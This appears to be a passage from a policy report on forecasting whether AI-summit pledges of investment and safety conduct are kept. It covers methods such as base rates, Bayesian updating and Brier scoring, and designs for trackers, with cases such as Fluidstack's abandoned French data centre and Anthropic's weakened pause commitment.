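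| G20 promises from 2023 and 2024 | 73% and 50% of scores | Fully kept | After about a year | 9 and 13 promises |

The average of this column would be meaningless because the rates measure different steps after different lengths of time, and some are shares of money while others are shares of promises. If donors paid 51% of the money for Gaza, that does not mean each donor had a 51% chance of paying in full.

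Suppose an established company announces a data centre. The base rate is 49% for Chinese plants abroad, 13% for power projects and 14% for the middle of the five Indian counts. The Chinese plants seem the best match, because they were specific projects by companies that meant to own them. A forecaster might give them 60% weight and the other two 20% each, for an estimate of 35%. The weights are a judgement, but writing them down lets others try their own.

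Some evidence supports weighting by similarity. *Reference class forecasting*, by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, reviews 61 articles on the method, mostly about the cost of large projects. In one experiment, forecasts weighted towards the most similar cases beat regression models. The review also describes an unavoidable trade-off in which a narrow class matches the new project better but contains fewer cases, so chance affects its average more.

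Most of the studies found that reference classes improved forecasts, but a long study of a large Danish public project found no improvement. The study's explanation was that the people applying the method had the same interests and biases as before. For example, a minister who wants a high estimate can choose the Global Fund as the reference class, and an opponent who wants a low one can choose green hydrogen. Choosing the class before looking up its rate makes it harder to pick one that gives the preferred estimate.

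A low rate can also result from promises that cost nothing to make. A column published by the Cato Institute reports that companies carried out 11% of their stated investment plans in Uttar Pradesh but only 5% in Tamil Nadu, one of India's top destinations for investment. These rates are useful for judging how seriously to take a company's plan, but they don't show which state is the better place to build.

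### The formula for money

The amount of new money that a pledge will provide is the headline figure multiplied by four factors:

**Expected new money by date t = headline × share counted once × share that is new × share paid by t × value per unit of face value**

Suppose a government announces €10 billion for public computing centres at a summit in mid-2027, to be spent over five years, half as grants and half as loans. The table shows an estimate of how much new money the government will have provided by mid-2030. Each percentage applies to the amount left after the line above.

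| Factor | Low | Central | High | Basis for the central figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted once | 80% | 90% | 100% | Judgement, because an earlier AI strategy lists some of the same centres |
| New | 30% | 50% | 80% | About half of climate finance was new compared with 2009 |
| Paid by mid-2030 | 30% | 50% | 75% | Haiti and Gaza after two to three years |
| Value per euro | 50% | 70% | 90% | Grants count in full and loans at 40%, their grant equivalent |
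| New money | €0.4bn | €1.6bn | €5.4bn | |

In the central case, a €10 billion pledge falls to €9 billion once double counting is removed. Of that, €4.5 billion is new money, of which €2.25 billion is paid, yielding €1.6 billion in value.

The outer columns are too extreme because they require all four factors to turn out badly, or all four to turn out well. A more realistic approach treats each factor's low and high figures as the ends of an 80% range, with a 10% chance that the true value lies below it and a 10% chance that it lies above. If the factors vary independently, some of the errors cancel out. To combine the factors, we take the logarithm of the ratio between each factor's low figure and its central value, square these logarithms, add them up and take the square root, then do the same for the high figures. This gives a range of roughly €0.7 billion to €3.1 billion.

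Some questions don't require all four factors. To judge whether the government keeps its promise, one can ignore novelty and loan terms and expect payments of €4.5 billion. To estimate how many computers the money will buy, one should count loans in full. The last factor is usually 100% for a company's own data centre, but it could be well under 50% for computing credits.

New money may also arrive more slowly than old money, which is often in the budget already. Suppose €4.5 billion of the pledge is old and €4.5 billion is new, and by mid-2030 the government has paid 90% of the old money but only 30% of the new, or 60% overall. Using 60% in the formula would give €2.7 billion of new money paid, twice the actual €1.35 billion. The payment rate should come from pledges that required new spending, which is a reason to use the rates for Haiti and Gaza rather than the rate for Syria.

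### Estimates that already combine several factors

Some published rates already include more than one of these discounts, and applying them again would make the estimate too low.

- The rates for Indian summits compare money invested with money announced. If two companies announced the same factory, it could arrive only once, so the rate already allows for double counting. The "counted once" factor should then be 100%.
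- Oxfam's "true value" of climate finance already counts only the gift portion of loans, so applying a grant equivalent on top would discount them twice.
- The ONE Campaign's $343 billion "black hole" combines missing payments with mislabelled projects, so it can't serve as a payment rate.
- The 7% for green hydrogen covers both late and abandoned plants, so it needs no further reduction for cancellations. It is also not a forecast of how many plants companies will eventually build.

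The 7% figure for hydrogen compares total construction with the early plans. The chance that any one of those plans would finish on time was lower, close to zero. Odenweller and Ueckerdt found that of the capacity announced by 2021, 86% was late, 14% had disappeared from the database and virtually none was on time. Most of the 0.3 gigawatts completed in 2023 must therefore have come from projects announced later.

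### Updating an estimate about conduct

A promise about conduct usually needs a probability instead of an amount. A Bayesian update is a simple way to estimate that probability. It starts with a range of possible rates and adjusts the range as evidence comes in.

To estimate how likely a company is to publish a safety framework after promising to, a forecaster could start by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Statisticians call this a flat prior and write it as Beta(1, 1). Each company that published adds one to the first number, and each that did not adds one to the second. Zhang and colleagues report that 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories had published, which gives Beta(13, 9). Its mean is 13 ÷ (13 + 9), or 59%.

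This is almost the same as the raw 60%, but the method also shows how uncertain the figure is. There is a 95% chance that the underlying rate lies between 38% and 78%, if the signatories acted independently and are typical of the companies in question.

The result also depends on what counts as a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 published policies and six companies without one. The other two signatories are borderline. IBM has summarised how it already governs AI, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Counting both as successes gives Beta(15, 7), with a mean of 68% and a range of 48–85%.

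None of this helps much in estimating whether a company would hold back a dangerous model, because abandoning a model could cost billions, far more than publishing a document. One way to express this weak connection is to count each of the 20 companies as only a tenth of an observation. The result is Beta(2.2, 1.8), which has a mean of 55% and a 95% range so wide (12–93%) that the forecaster knows almost nothing.

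The mean stays near 50% only because of the flat prior, not because evidence suggests that about half of companies would keep the promise. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is more relevant. Counting it as one full failure lowers the mean to 44%, but a single famous case is hardly a fair sample. For a promise this difficult, it is more honest to give the wide range and say that any lower estimate depends on a judgement about what the company would lose.

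### Counting promises or money

Companies had dropped 307 of the 559 renewable energy memoranda signed in Gujarat up to 2017, according to Madhyamam. They had not dropped the other 45%, but only 7% of the promised money had arrived. Across industries, the state's official success rate by count was about two thirds, but studies mentioned in *If all the investments promised at Vibrant Gujarat were added up* (Venkataramakrishnan, 2015) suggest that less than 9% of the promised investment materialised.

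Weighting by size can raise the delivery rate as well as lower it. Since 2019, more than 100 clean energy projects have completed New York's grid approval process. In June 2026 developers were building 14 of them, or at most 14%, but these made up about a third of the capacity, according to NYISO's *What's Delaying the Completion of Energy Projects in New York?* (2026). The share of pledges delivered suits a forecast for one ordinary pledge, while the share of money delivered suits a forecast for a summit's total.

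A total can also depend on a single giant pledge. Suppose companies announce €100 billion in one €60 billion project and 40 projects of €1 billion, each with a 50% chance of going ahead. The expected total is €50 billion, but the actual total will almost certainly be close to either €20 billion or €80 billion. A forecaster should give both outcomes, because the total is very unlikely to be near €50 billion. With 100 equal projects, it would probably fall between €40 billion and €60 billion. Reliance and Adani's plans account for 88% of India's official total, so a forecast for India should look more like the first case.

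### Pledges that are not yet due

A survival curve shows the share of pledges still unpaid at each age, using data from each pledge for as long as it has been tracked. Including new pledges in a simple average lowers it because nobody has had time to pay them, while excluding them wastes data on the first year or two.

In this invented example, a tracker follows 100 pledges, some of them very recent.

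| Year after the pledge | Unpaid pledges old enough to follow | Paid that year | Share paid that year | Still unpaid at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 70 | 21 | 30% | 63% |
| 3 | 40 | 16 | 40% | 38% |

After the first year, 90 pledges are unpaid, but 20 are too recent to have a second year. Donors pay 30% of the remaining 70 in the second year, so the estimated unpaid share falls from 90% to 63%. Another nine pledges are excluded because they are too recent to have a third year. The final estimate is that donors pay 62% of pledges within three years, although the tracker has recorded payments on only 47 of the 100.

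Cancelled pledges count as unpaid. Excluding them along with the recent ones would treat them as if donors might still pay them at the usual rate, which would make the estimate too high.

The curve also assumes that new pledges will be delivered as fast as old ones, but they may be slower. The typical American power plant that opened in 2008 did so 22 months after requesting a grid connection, compared with 55 months for one that opened in 2024. A curve based on older projects would therefore give completion dates that are too early for today's data centres.

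Even without a full curve, one can calculate limits on the final success rate. Of the power projects with a signed grid agreement, 49% were operating, 36% had withdrawn, and most of the others were still active. Their final success rate will therefore be at least 49%, if the operating plants stay open, and at most about 64%.

### Missing outcomes

Of the 1,041 companies with emissions targets, 320 never disclosed an outcome, so the success rate depends heavily on how one counts them.

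| Treatment of the 320 companies | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 88% |
| Assume that 37% met their targets | 72% |
| Assume that all of them failed | 61% |

Jiang and colleagues estimated from emissions data that 63% of the disappeared companies with absolute targets would have missed them. The middle row applies that rate to all the disappeared companies, on the assumption that the others were similar. A missing result does not always mean the company failed, because some companies had replaced their old target with a more ambitious one. But failure is much more likely when a result is missing than when one is reported.

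The aid figures have the same problem, because Oxfam could choose only conferences with payment records. Wang and colleagues took the strictest approach, giving AI companies no credit without public evidence. A forecaster can show readers how much the treatment of missing cases affects the rate by publishing it both with and without them.

### One shock, many pledges

Twenty pledges from one summit provide less evidence about delivery than twenty independent pledges would, because one donor may have made several of them, and a recession or a fall in demand for AI could affect them all.

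Suppose each of 20 companies has a 60% chance of building its data centre. If their decisions are independent, there is less than a 1% chance that six or fewer will build. Now suppose there is a 25% chance of a crash, and each company's chance of building is 15% in a crash and 75% otherwise. The expected number of data centres is still 12, but the chance that six or fewer companies build rises to about 24%.

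Past rates have the same weakness. Even a large sample may be a poor guide to different conditions if it comes from a single boom or crisis. The hydrogen plants due in 2023 faced high interest rates and the effects of Europe's energy crisis, so their record may be worse than usual.

### What should raise or lower the estimate

After choosing a starting rate, a forecaster can adjust it for details of the new pledge. Evidence supports some of these adjustments, but others rest mainly on judgement.

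| Feature | Effect on the estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Signed contract or agreement | Up, often a lot | Evidence from aid funds and power projects |
| Final investment decision | Up, but less for punctuality | Evidence from hydrogen plants |
| Reporting by outsiders | Up slightly | Mixed evidence |
| Stated deadline | Down slightly | Evidence from G20 promises, though missed deadlines are also easier to spot |
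| Money that the giver still has to raise | Down | Evidence from G20 promises |
| Named payer | Up | Judgement |
| Approved budget line | Up | Mostly judgement, with some support from Syria |
| "Up to" or "mobilise" in the wording | Down | Judgement |

Contracts have the strongest evidence, but they don't guarantee delivery. Developers withdraw more than 40% of power projects after signing a grid agreement, according to the American Public Power Association. Of the hydrogen capacity that had a final investment decision or was under construction in 2022, only 8% was finished on schedule in 2023, but none of the projects without a final investment decision was on time.

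Outside reporting seems to help a little. Companies with more media coverage of their emissions met their targets more often, though those companies may differ in other ways. The media reported only three of the 88 failed targets. Jiang and colleagues found no significant penalty from investors or ratings agencies for the failures, even though announcing the targets had improved the companies' environmental ratings.

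Adjustments work best on the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The 35% estimate for the data centre equals odds of 0.54. Signing a grid agreement raised the odds for American power projects about fourfold. But some of the Chinese plants behind the 35% had probably signed contracts already, so doubling the odds is a safer guess. That gives odds of 1.08, or a probability of 52%.

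These features often occur together. A pledge with a signed contract nearly always has a named payer and often has a budget line, so raising the estimate separately for all three would count much of the same information three times.

### Scoring the forecasts

A 60% forecast can be sound even if the event doesn't happen, so it takes a set of forecasts to show whether a forecaster's probabilities were any good. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. For each forecast, it is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

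The table compares an invented forecaster with someone who simply used the base rates.

| Promise | Happened? | Forecast | Score | Base rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company publishes a safety framework | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 59% | 0.17 |
| G20 member fully keeps a promise | No | 40% | 0.16 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Data centre with a grid agreement opens | No | 60% | 0.36 | 49% | 0.24 |
| Data centre with only a grid request opens | No | 10% | 0.01 | 19% | 0.04 |
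| Average | | | 0.14 | | 0.17 |

The forecaster's adjustments helped overall but made the third forecast worse. Four promises are too few to tell skill from luck. With dozens, the forecaster can also check calibration, meaning whether about 60% of the events given a 60% chance happened.

Forecasts of money are ranges, so they need a different score. About eight in ten of a forecaster's 80% ranges should contain the true amount. But anyone could achieve that with very wide ranges, so the score should also penalise width. The interval score for an 80% range is its width plus ten times the distance by which the true amount falls outside it.

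For the €10 billion pledge, only the payments can be scored, because nobody can observe what the government would have spent without it. The earlier inputs give an 80% range of €2.7 billion to €6.8 billion for payments by mid-2030. If the government has paid €2.4 billion by then, the range missed by €0.3 billion, and its score is 7.1, which is its width of 4.1 plus a penalty of 3 for the miss. A more cautious range of €1 billion to €9 billion would have included the actual figure but scored 8, which is worse.

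Forecasters have to write the scoring rules before the results arrive. The rules should state which document settles the question and what happens if no document appears. If payment arrives a month after the stated date, the forecast for that date still scores as a failure, even though the pledge may be kept in the end.

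## How to track AI summit commitments

Scoring a forecast requires the exact wording of the promise and dated evidence of what followed. Several organisations track AI companies' safety promises, but there seems to be no similar public record of the investments announced at AI summits. The design below would work for both.

### What each entry needs

A record should have one entry for each promise, because a single announcement can contain several. *SoftBank Group and Sesterce Launch Joint Venture* (Ashish, 2026) describes a plan for a data centre at Bosquel in northern France, 400 permanent jobs and an $11.65 million fund for local AI projects. The companies could build the data centre and never pay into the fund, so the record needs three entries.

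| Field | What goes in it | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A number that never changes | Losing a pledge when a project changes its name |
| Wording and source | The exact words, with an archived copy | Judging a promise by a later, weaker version |
| Who owes what to whom | One named giver and one recipient | Crediting one company with another's work |
| Amount | The original currency, including any "up to" | Treating a maximum as a promise |
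| New or old | The date of the first announcement | Counting a repeat as new money |
| Deadline | A date, or "none stated" | Calling a pledge late before it is due |
| Step reached | Pledge, firm commitment, disbursement or working result | Reporting a contract as a payment |
| Evidence | The document that proves the step, and who wrote it | Relying on the giver's word without noticing |
| Last checked | A date | Mistaking old information for current |
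| Links | Other entries that may include the same money | Double counting |

For a promise about conduct, the amount field holds the action that would fulfil it. The steps, in order, are a statement, a published policy, practice and outside verification.

When an entry needs updating, editors should add a dated line and leave the earlier ones unchanged. If a pledge has no deadline, they can set a review date, as long as they label it as their own.

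### A money pledge: Fluidstack

Fluidstack's abandoned French data centre is a good test case because the pledge was fairly specific and another company has taken over the site. The identifier in this entry is made up.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AIS-2025-017 |
| Wording | "up to 1 gigawatt of dedicated AI compute power" |
| Source | Fluidstack's statement at the Paris summit, in World Nuclear News |
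| Who owes it, and to whom | Fluidstack, to the French government |
| Amount | €10bn for a first phase with about 500,000 AI chips |
| New or old | New in February 2025 |
| Deadline | First phase running by the end of 2026 |
| Step reached | Pledge, in a memorandum of understanding |
| Status | Abandoned |
| Evidence | Bloomberg's report of 18 March 2026, cited by The Energy Mag |
| Delivered | No working capacity |
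| Links | France's €109bn total; SoftBank's pledge for the same site |
| Last checked | 5 December 2026 |

The evidence is second-hand, so a statement from Fluidstack or the local authority would improve the entry. The status history shows what a reader would have seen at each date.

| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Fluidstack signs the memorandum | Pledge, not yet due |
| Before March 2026 | Local authorities choose its project for Bosquel | Pledge, with a site |
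| March 2026 | Fluidstack withdraws | Abandoned |
| May 2026 | SoftBank's joint venture wins the site | Abandoned, with a link to a new entry |
| End of 2026 | The original deadline passes | Abandoned and undelivered |

SoftBank Group (2026) calls the Bosquel campus a key part of its wider plan for France, which it puts at up to €75 billion in a separate announcement (SoftBank Group, 2026). The Bosquel entry should therefore link to the €75 billion plan as its parent and to Fluidstack as a related entry, and only the €75 billion should count towards a total.

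Fluidstack's €10 billion has to stay in the denominator of the delivery ratio, because removing abandoned projects inflates the ratio. On the strict count, investors pledged €74.4 billion in Paris. If the others eventually deliver half of their €64.4 billion, the delivery ratio is 43% with Fluidstack included and 50% without it.

*Fluidstack*, from the commercial directory Baxtel, does part of this well by keeping its page on the project and marking the project as withdrawn. But the page includes news from November 2026 and still describes the local authority as looking for another operator, more than five months after SoftBank's venture won the site. A date beside each fact would warn readers that it may be out of date.

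### A conduct pledge: Anthropic

A tracker should have a separate entry for each clause of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments for each company that signed them in Seoul, because a company can keep one clause and break another. For example, one entry would cover Anthropic's promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | AIS-2024-003b |
| Wording | "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep risks below its thresholds |
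| Source | The UK government page, first published on 21 May 2024 |
| Who owes it, and to whom | Anthropic, to the British and South Korean governments and the public |
| Action that would count | Delaying or cancelling a model whose risks are too high |
| New or old | Old in part, since Anthropic's 2023 policy had a similar promise |
| Deadline | None; it applies to every model |
| Step reached | Published policy, with some evidence of practice |
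| Status | Weakened |
| Evidence | Dated versions of Anthropic's policy |
| Links | AIS-2024-003a, the promise to publish a safety framework |
| Last checked | 5 December 2026 |

The two clauses have had very different histories.

| Date | Event | Publishing a framework | Holding back a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes version 1.0 | Done before the promise | Not yet promised at a summit |
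| May 2024 | Anthropic signs in Seoul | Already met | Promised, untested |
| February 2025 | The deadline for frameworks passes | Kept | Untested |
| May 2025 | Anthropic applies stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | Kept | Some evidence of practice |
| February 2026 | Version 3.0 drops the promise to pause | Kept | Weakened |

Giving Anthropic a single mark for all the Seoul commitments would hide this difference. "Weakened" is also fairer than "broken", because nobody has shown that Anthropic released a model it should have held back. Version 3.0 added risk reports and external review, according to the news site gentic.news, and the entry should mention those too.

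METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026. Someone who checked the policy once a year would miss most of the changes.

Other companies' entries would need the same correction. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports on an index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. Several reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, so a tracker should cite the policy texts as its main evidence and the reviewers' judgement as support.

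### What aid and climate databases do well

Three older reporting systems have already dealt with many of these problems, though none of them starts with the pledge.

| System | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI) | Individual payments, with dates, payers and recipients | Organisations that don't publish, and links between many records |
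| The OECD's aid project database | Commitments and payments by project, in a common format | Most pledges, and anything from the past several months |
| UN climate reporting tables | Whether each sum is committed or paid, and why donors call it new | A shared definition of "new", and recent years |

IATI is a common format in which governments, UN agencies and charities publish data on their own projects. Each project has a permanent identifier. When a charity receives a grant, it can cite the donor's identifier in its own file, which lets anyone follow the money from one organisation to the next. If the charity leaves the identifier out, the data no longer links the two records, and anyone who adds the two files together will count the grant twice. The format has codes for pledges, but publishers don't always use them. OCHA, for instance, leaves pledges out of its files.

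The OECD's database is slower but more consistent. Governments report once a year and OECD staff check the reports, which makes countries easier to compare. It can still be hard to match a commitment to the payments that follow it, so the ONE Campaign's researchers needed record-linking software. A permanent identifier on every payment would have saved them much of that work.

Under the Paris Agreement, governments fill in standard climate finance tables every two years. They have to explain how they decided that their money was new and additional, which few other reporting systems require. But each government chooses its own test, so the answers can't be added up. People tracking AI summit commitments could ask the same question but apply one baseline to every answer.

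A record of AI pledges could combine IATI's identifiers, the OECD's outside checks and the UN's question about whether the money is new. It would also need to start earlier than any of them, on the day of the announcement, because a system that starts with the contract would never have included Fluidstack.

### Who tracks AI promises now

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, made the quickest check on the Seoul commitments. Nine days after the deadline for safety frameworks, it graded the 16 original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. Ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment, and six of the 16 got an F. The highest grade was Anthropic's B−.

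ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) summarises the same tracker as showing that six companies fully met the commitments, four partly met them and six fell short. The first six got a B− at best, but the grades also reflected quality, and The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague at every company. A tracker should record whether a company met a commitment separately from how well it did so.

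The tracker's figure of six out of 16 companies (38%) is well below the 60% of signatories that had a framework in December 2025. The two figures don't measure how fast companies caught up, because some companies published late, the later count covered 20 companies, and publishing a framework is only one part of the commitment. It is unclear whether The Midas Project has updated its grades.

METR covers all 20 signatories and links to their policies, but does not grade them, so its list is more useful as evidence than as a quick verdict. METR also offers to help companies write their policies, so it is not completely independent of them.

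The Future of Life Institute's index examines what companies do in more detail. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies completed. The index isn't tied to any summit, so a company's grade can change even if it has kept every promise it made in Seoul.

The OECD runs a reporting framework for the code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023 for developers of advanced AI. Companies volunteer to answer a common set of questions about how they assess risks and how they test and protect their models. The OECD publishes the answers, so readers can compare companies and see what changes from one report to the next. But the OECD does not audit the answers or decide whether a company has followed the code, and companies with little to report can choose not to take part.

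#### The Partnership on AI's promise to track promises

After the New Delhi summit, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with more than 150 member organisations, made the broadest promise of this kind. In *Building Momentum*, it promised to track "past and future commitments" from the AI summits and report the status of each, but it set no deadline.

In July 2026, Partnership on AI (2026) announced a Global AI Progress Hub, which it said would begin to track actions that come out of international summits. The public will get access in spring 2027, shortly before the Geneva summit in June. By the definitions used here, the hub is still a pledge because it has been announced but has no public record yet.

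The plan has also shifted slightly. According to Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026), organisations will use the hub to share their own actions, progress and outcomes. This approach can miss promises nobody acted on. Fluidstack, for example, would have had little reason to submit an entry about a data centre it didn't build. To avoid this, the Partnership could enter every summit promise itself and invite the companies to add evidence.

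Partnership on AI will also need to show that it can judge its own backers. Its *Progress Through Partnership* lists Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft as its founders, and all five signed the Seoul commitments. The Partnership plans a separate annual report to assess the results, guided by a working group that includes people from outside its membership. That should help, especially if the group can publish a finding that a founder dislikes.

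*A Progress Report on Post-Deployment Governance Practices*, from the Partnership on AI, uses more than 150 documents to examine how 13 organisations report on the effects of their models. Smith (2026) notes in *Report on foundation model impacts released* that people now know more than ever about how AI is used, but still don't know how common harms and serious incidents are. The progress report is independent evidence on transparency, but it doesn't track individual summit promises.

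The UN has a similar hub for its own talks on AI governance. Governments and organisations submit initiatives, the UN features some of them, and contributors can update their entries through 2027, according to UN Afghanistan. The hub will presumably collect mostly successes, for the same reason.

| Tracker | Coverage | Who supplies the evidence | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Commitment Tracker | 16 companies, one summit | Watchdog, from public documents | Unclear since February 2025 |
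| METR's list | 20 companies, one summit | Companies' published policies | New policy versions added in 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute index | Nine companies, no particular summit | Reviewers, public documents and a survey | Latest edition July 2026 |
| OECD reporting framework | Companies that volunteer | The companies | Depends on new submissions |
| Partnership on AI's hub | Many sectors, with summits to follow | The organisations themselves | Opens to the public in spring 2027 |

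None of the four trackers that are already open checks whether companies built the data centres they announced. This is the largest gap, because most of the headlines from Paris and New Delhi were about money. It is also one of the easier gaps to fill, because outsiders can check building permits, grid agreements and finished buildings.

### Letting outsiders check a company's practice

A tracker that relies on public documents can't verify whether a company follows its safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an independent firm examine this from inside the company. A compliance review checks whether the company did what its framework requires. Assessing whether the framework is good enough is a separate task, which the paper calls an adequacy review.

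They outline three levels of ambition.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Large accounting firm | Accounting firm and AI evaluation firm | Accounting firm and specialists |
| Evidence | Policies and organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also operational records and technical systems |
| Public result | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
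| If the company falls short | No delay | Delays some actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delays some actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | Occasional | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version would add almost nothing to a public record, because readers would learn that a review took place but not its result. A tracker would need at least the middle version to change an entry from "published policy" to "outside verification".

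Accounting firms know how to run compliance reviews and keep secrets, but have little experience with the most capable AI models. Evaluation firms such as METR understand the models but, as of 2025, had never carried out a compliance review. Hiring both provides both kinds of expertise, but it costs more and can leave it unclear who is responsible for a mistake.

Reviewers may also be too lenient with a client they want to keep, and employees may hide problems because they fear retaliation or have a financial stake in a release. Homewood and colleagues suggest private interviews, whistleblower protection, and a reviewer who sells the company no other services. They report that Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised to commission reviews, so those promises deserve their own entries.

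When a company removes a difficult promise from its framework, its compliance review becomes easier to pass, even if the reviewers are good. The tracker therefore has to compare the reviewed framework with the version in force when the company made its summit promise.

### How to word a promise so that people can check it

After scoring companies on their promises to the White House, Wang and colleagues made three recommendations. Each would make a tracker's work easier.

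Promises should be precise, stating both the goal and the evidence that would show it had been met. Homewood and colleagues give an example of an imprecise promise from Anthropic's 2025 policy, which said the company "may" ask outside experts for advice before deciding whether a model was safe enough. A precise version would state which test result would require the company to ask.

Commitments should also suit the companies that make them. The White House asked companies that mostly didn't develop models to protect model weights. The same problem can arise in a safety tracker. Mistral, a French developer that releases its models' weights, told Axios that the Future of Life Institute's index penalises open models, whose users can build in their own safeguards. That is a fair argument for a different promise, but it does not excuse Mistral from the one it signed in Seoul. METR's list from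 late 2025 still had Mistral among the companies without a framework.

Finally, the public should be able to verify a promise, for instance through the six-month reports that Wang and colleagues recommend. They found that a later set of White House promises, on sexual images made or shared without consent, already followed some of their advice.

A data centre pledge that met all three tests might read: "By 31 December 2029, we will run 200 megawatts of AI computing at our Lille site. We will spend at least €2 billion of our own money, none of it announced before today, and publish audited spending figures every March." This example is invented, but each part of it corresponds to a field in the record.

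### Secrecy, cost and weaker promises

Companies have good reasons to keep some evidence private, such as details of how they protect their model weights. Outside reviewers can also leak information. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, someone who found a weakness during a security review later used it to steal banking data.

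Most fields in a record can be filled in without revealing secrets. A company can publish which clauses a review covered and whether it passed, while only the reviewer and a regulator see the details. If companies don't publish at least that much, private disclosure can replace public evidence altogether. The Partnership on AI warns that voluntary promises and recent laws already rely more and more on information that companies share privately.

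Keeping the record would be cheap. Checking 300 entries twice a year, at an hour and a half per check, would take 900 hours, or about half a year's work for one person. Compliance reviews cost much more because they involve reviewers' fees and take up managers' time, and they could be too expensive for a small developer. It makes sense to expect them first from the largest companies, whose models carry the most risk and who can easily afford them.

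A more serious objection is that strict tracking could lead companies to promise less, or to word their promises too vaguely to check. A tracker can reduce the incentive to be vague by counting the uncheckable promises too. If a company makes ten promises, keeps the four that outsiders can check, and words the other six too vaguely to judge, the tracker should report "four kept, six uncheckable" rather than "100% kept".

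Smaller promises are less of a problem when they concern money. A government that is promised €4 billion and receives it can plan power lines and training courses better than one that is promised €10 billion and receives €4 billion. Weaker safety promises could be a serious loss, because employees and regulators can't hold a company to a pause it never promised. Tracking may have been one reason four companies weakened their promises to pause, although Anthropic blamed competition. To avoid punishing honesty, a tracker could distinguish companies that announce and explain a change in advance from those that quietly miss a deadline.

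Some evidence also suggests that companies don't simply withdraw when outsiders grade them. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that companies showed little or no interest in its survey at first, but that five of the nine completed the latest one. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral didn't reply, and Tegmark has an interest in saying that participation has grown.
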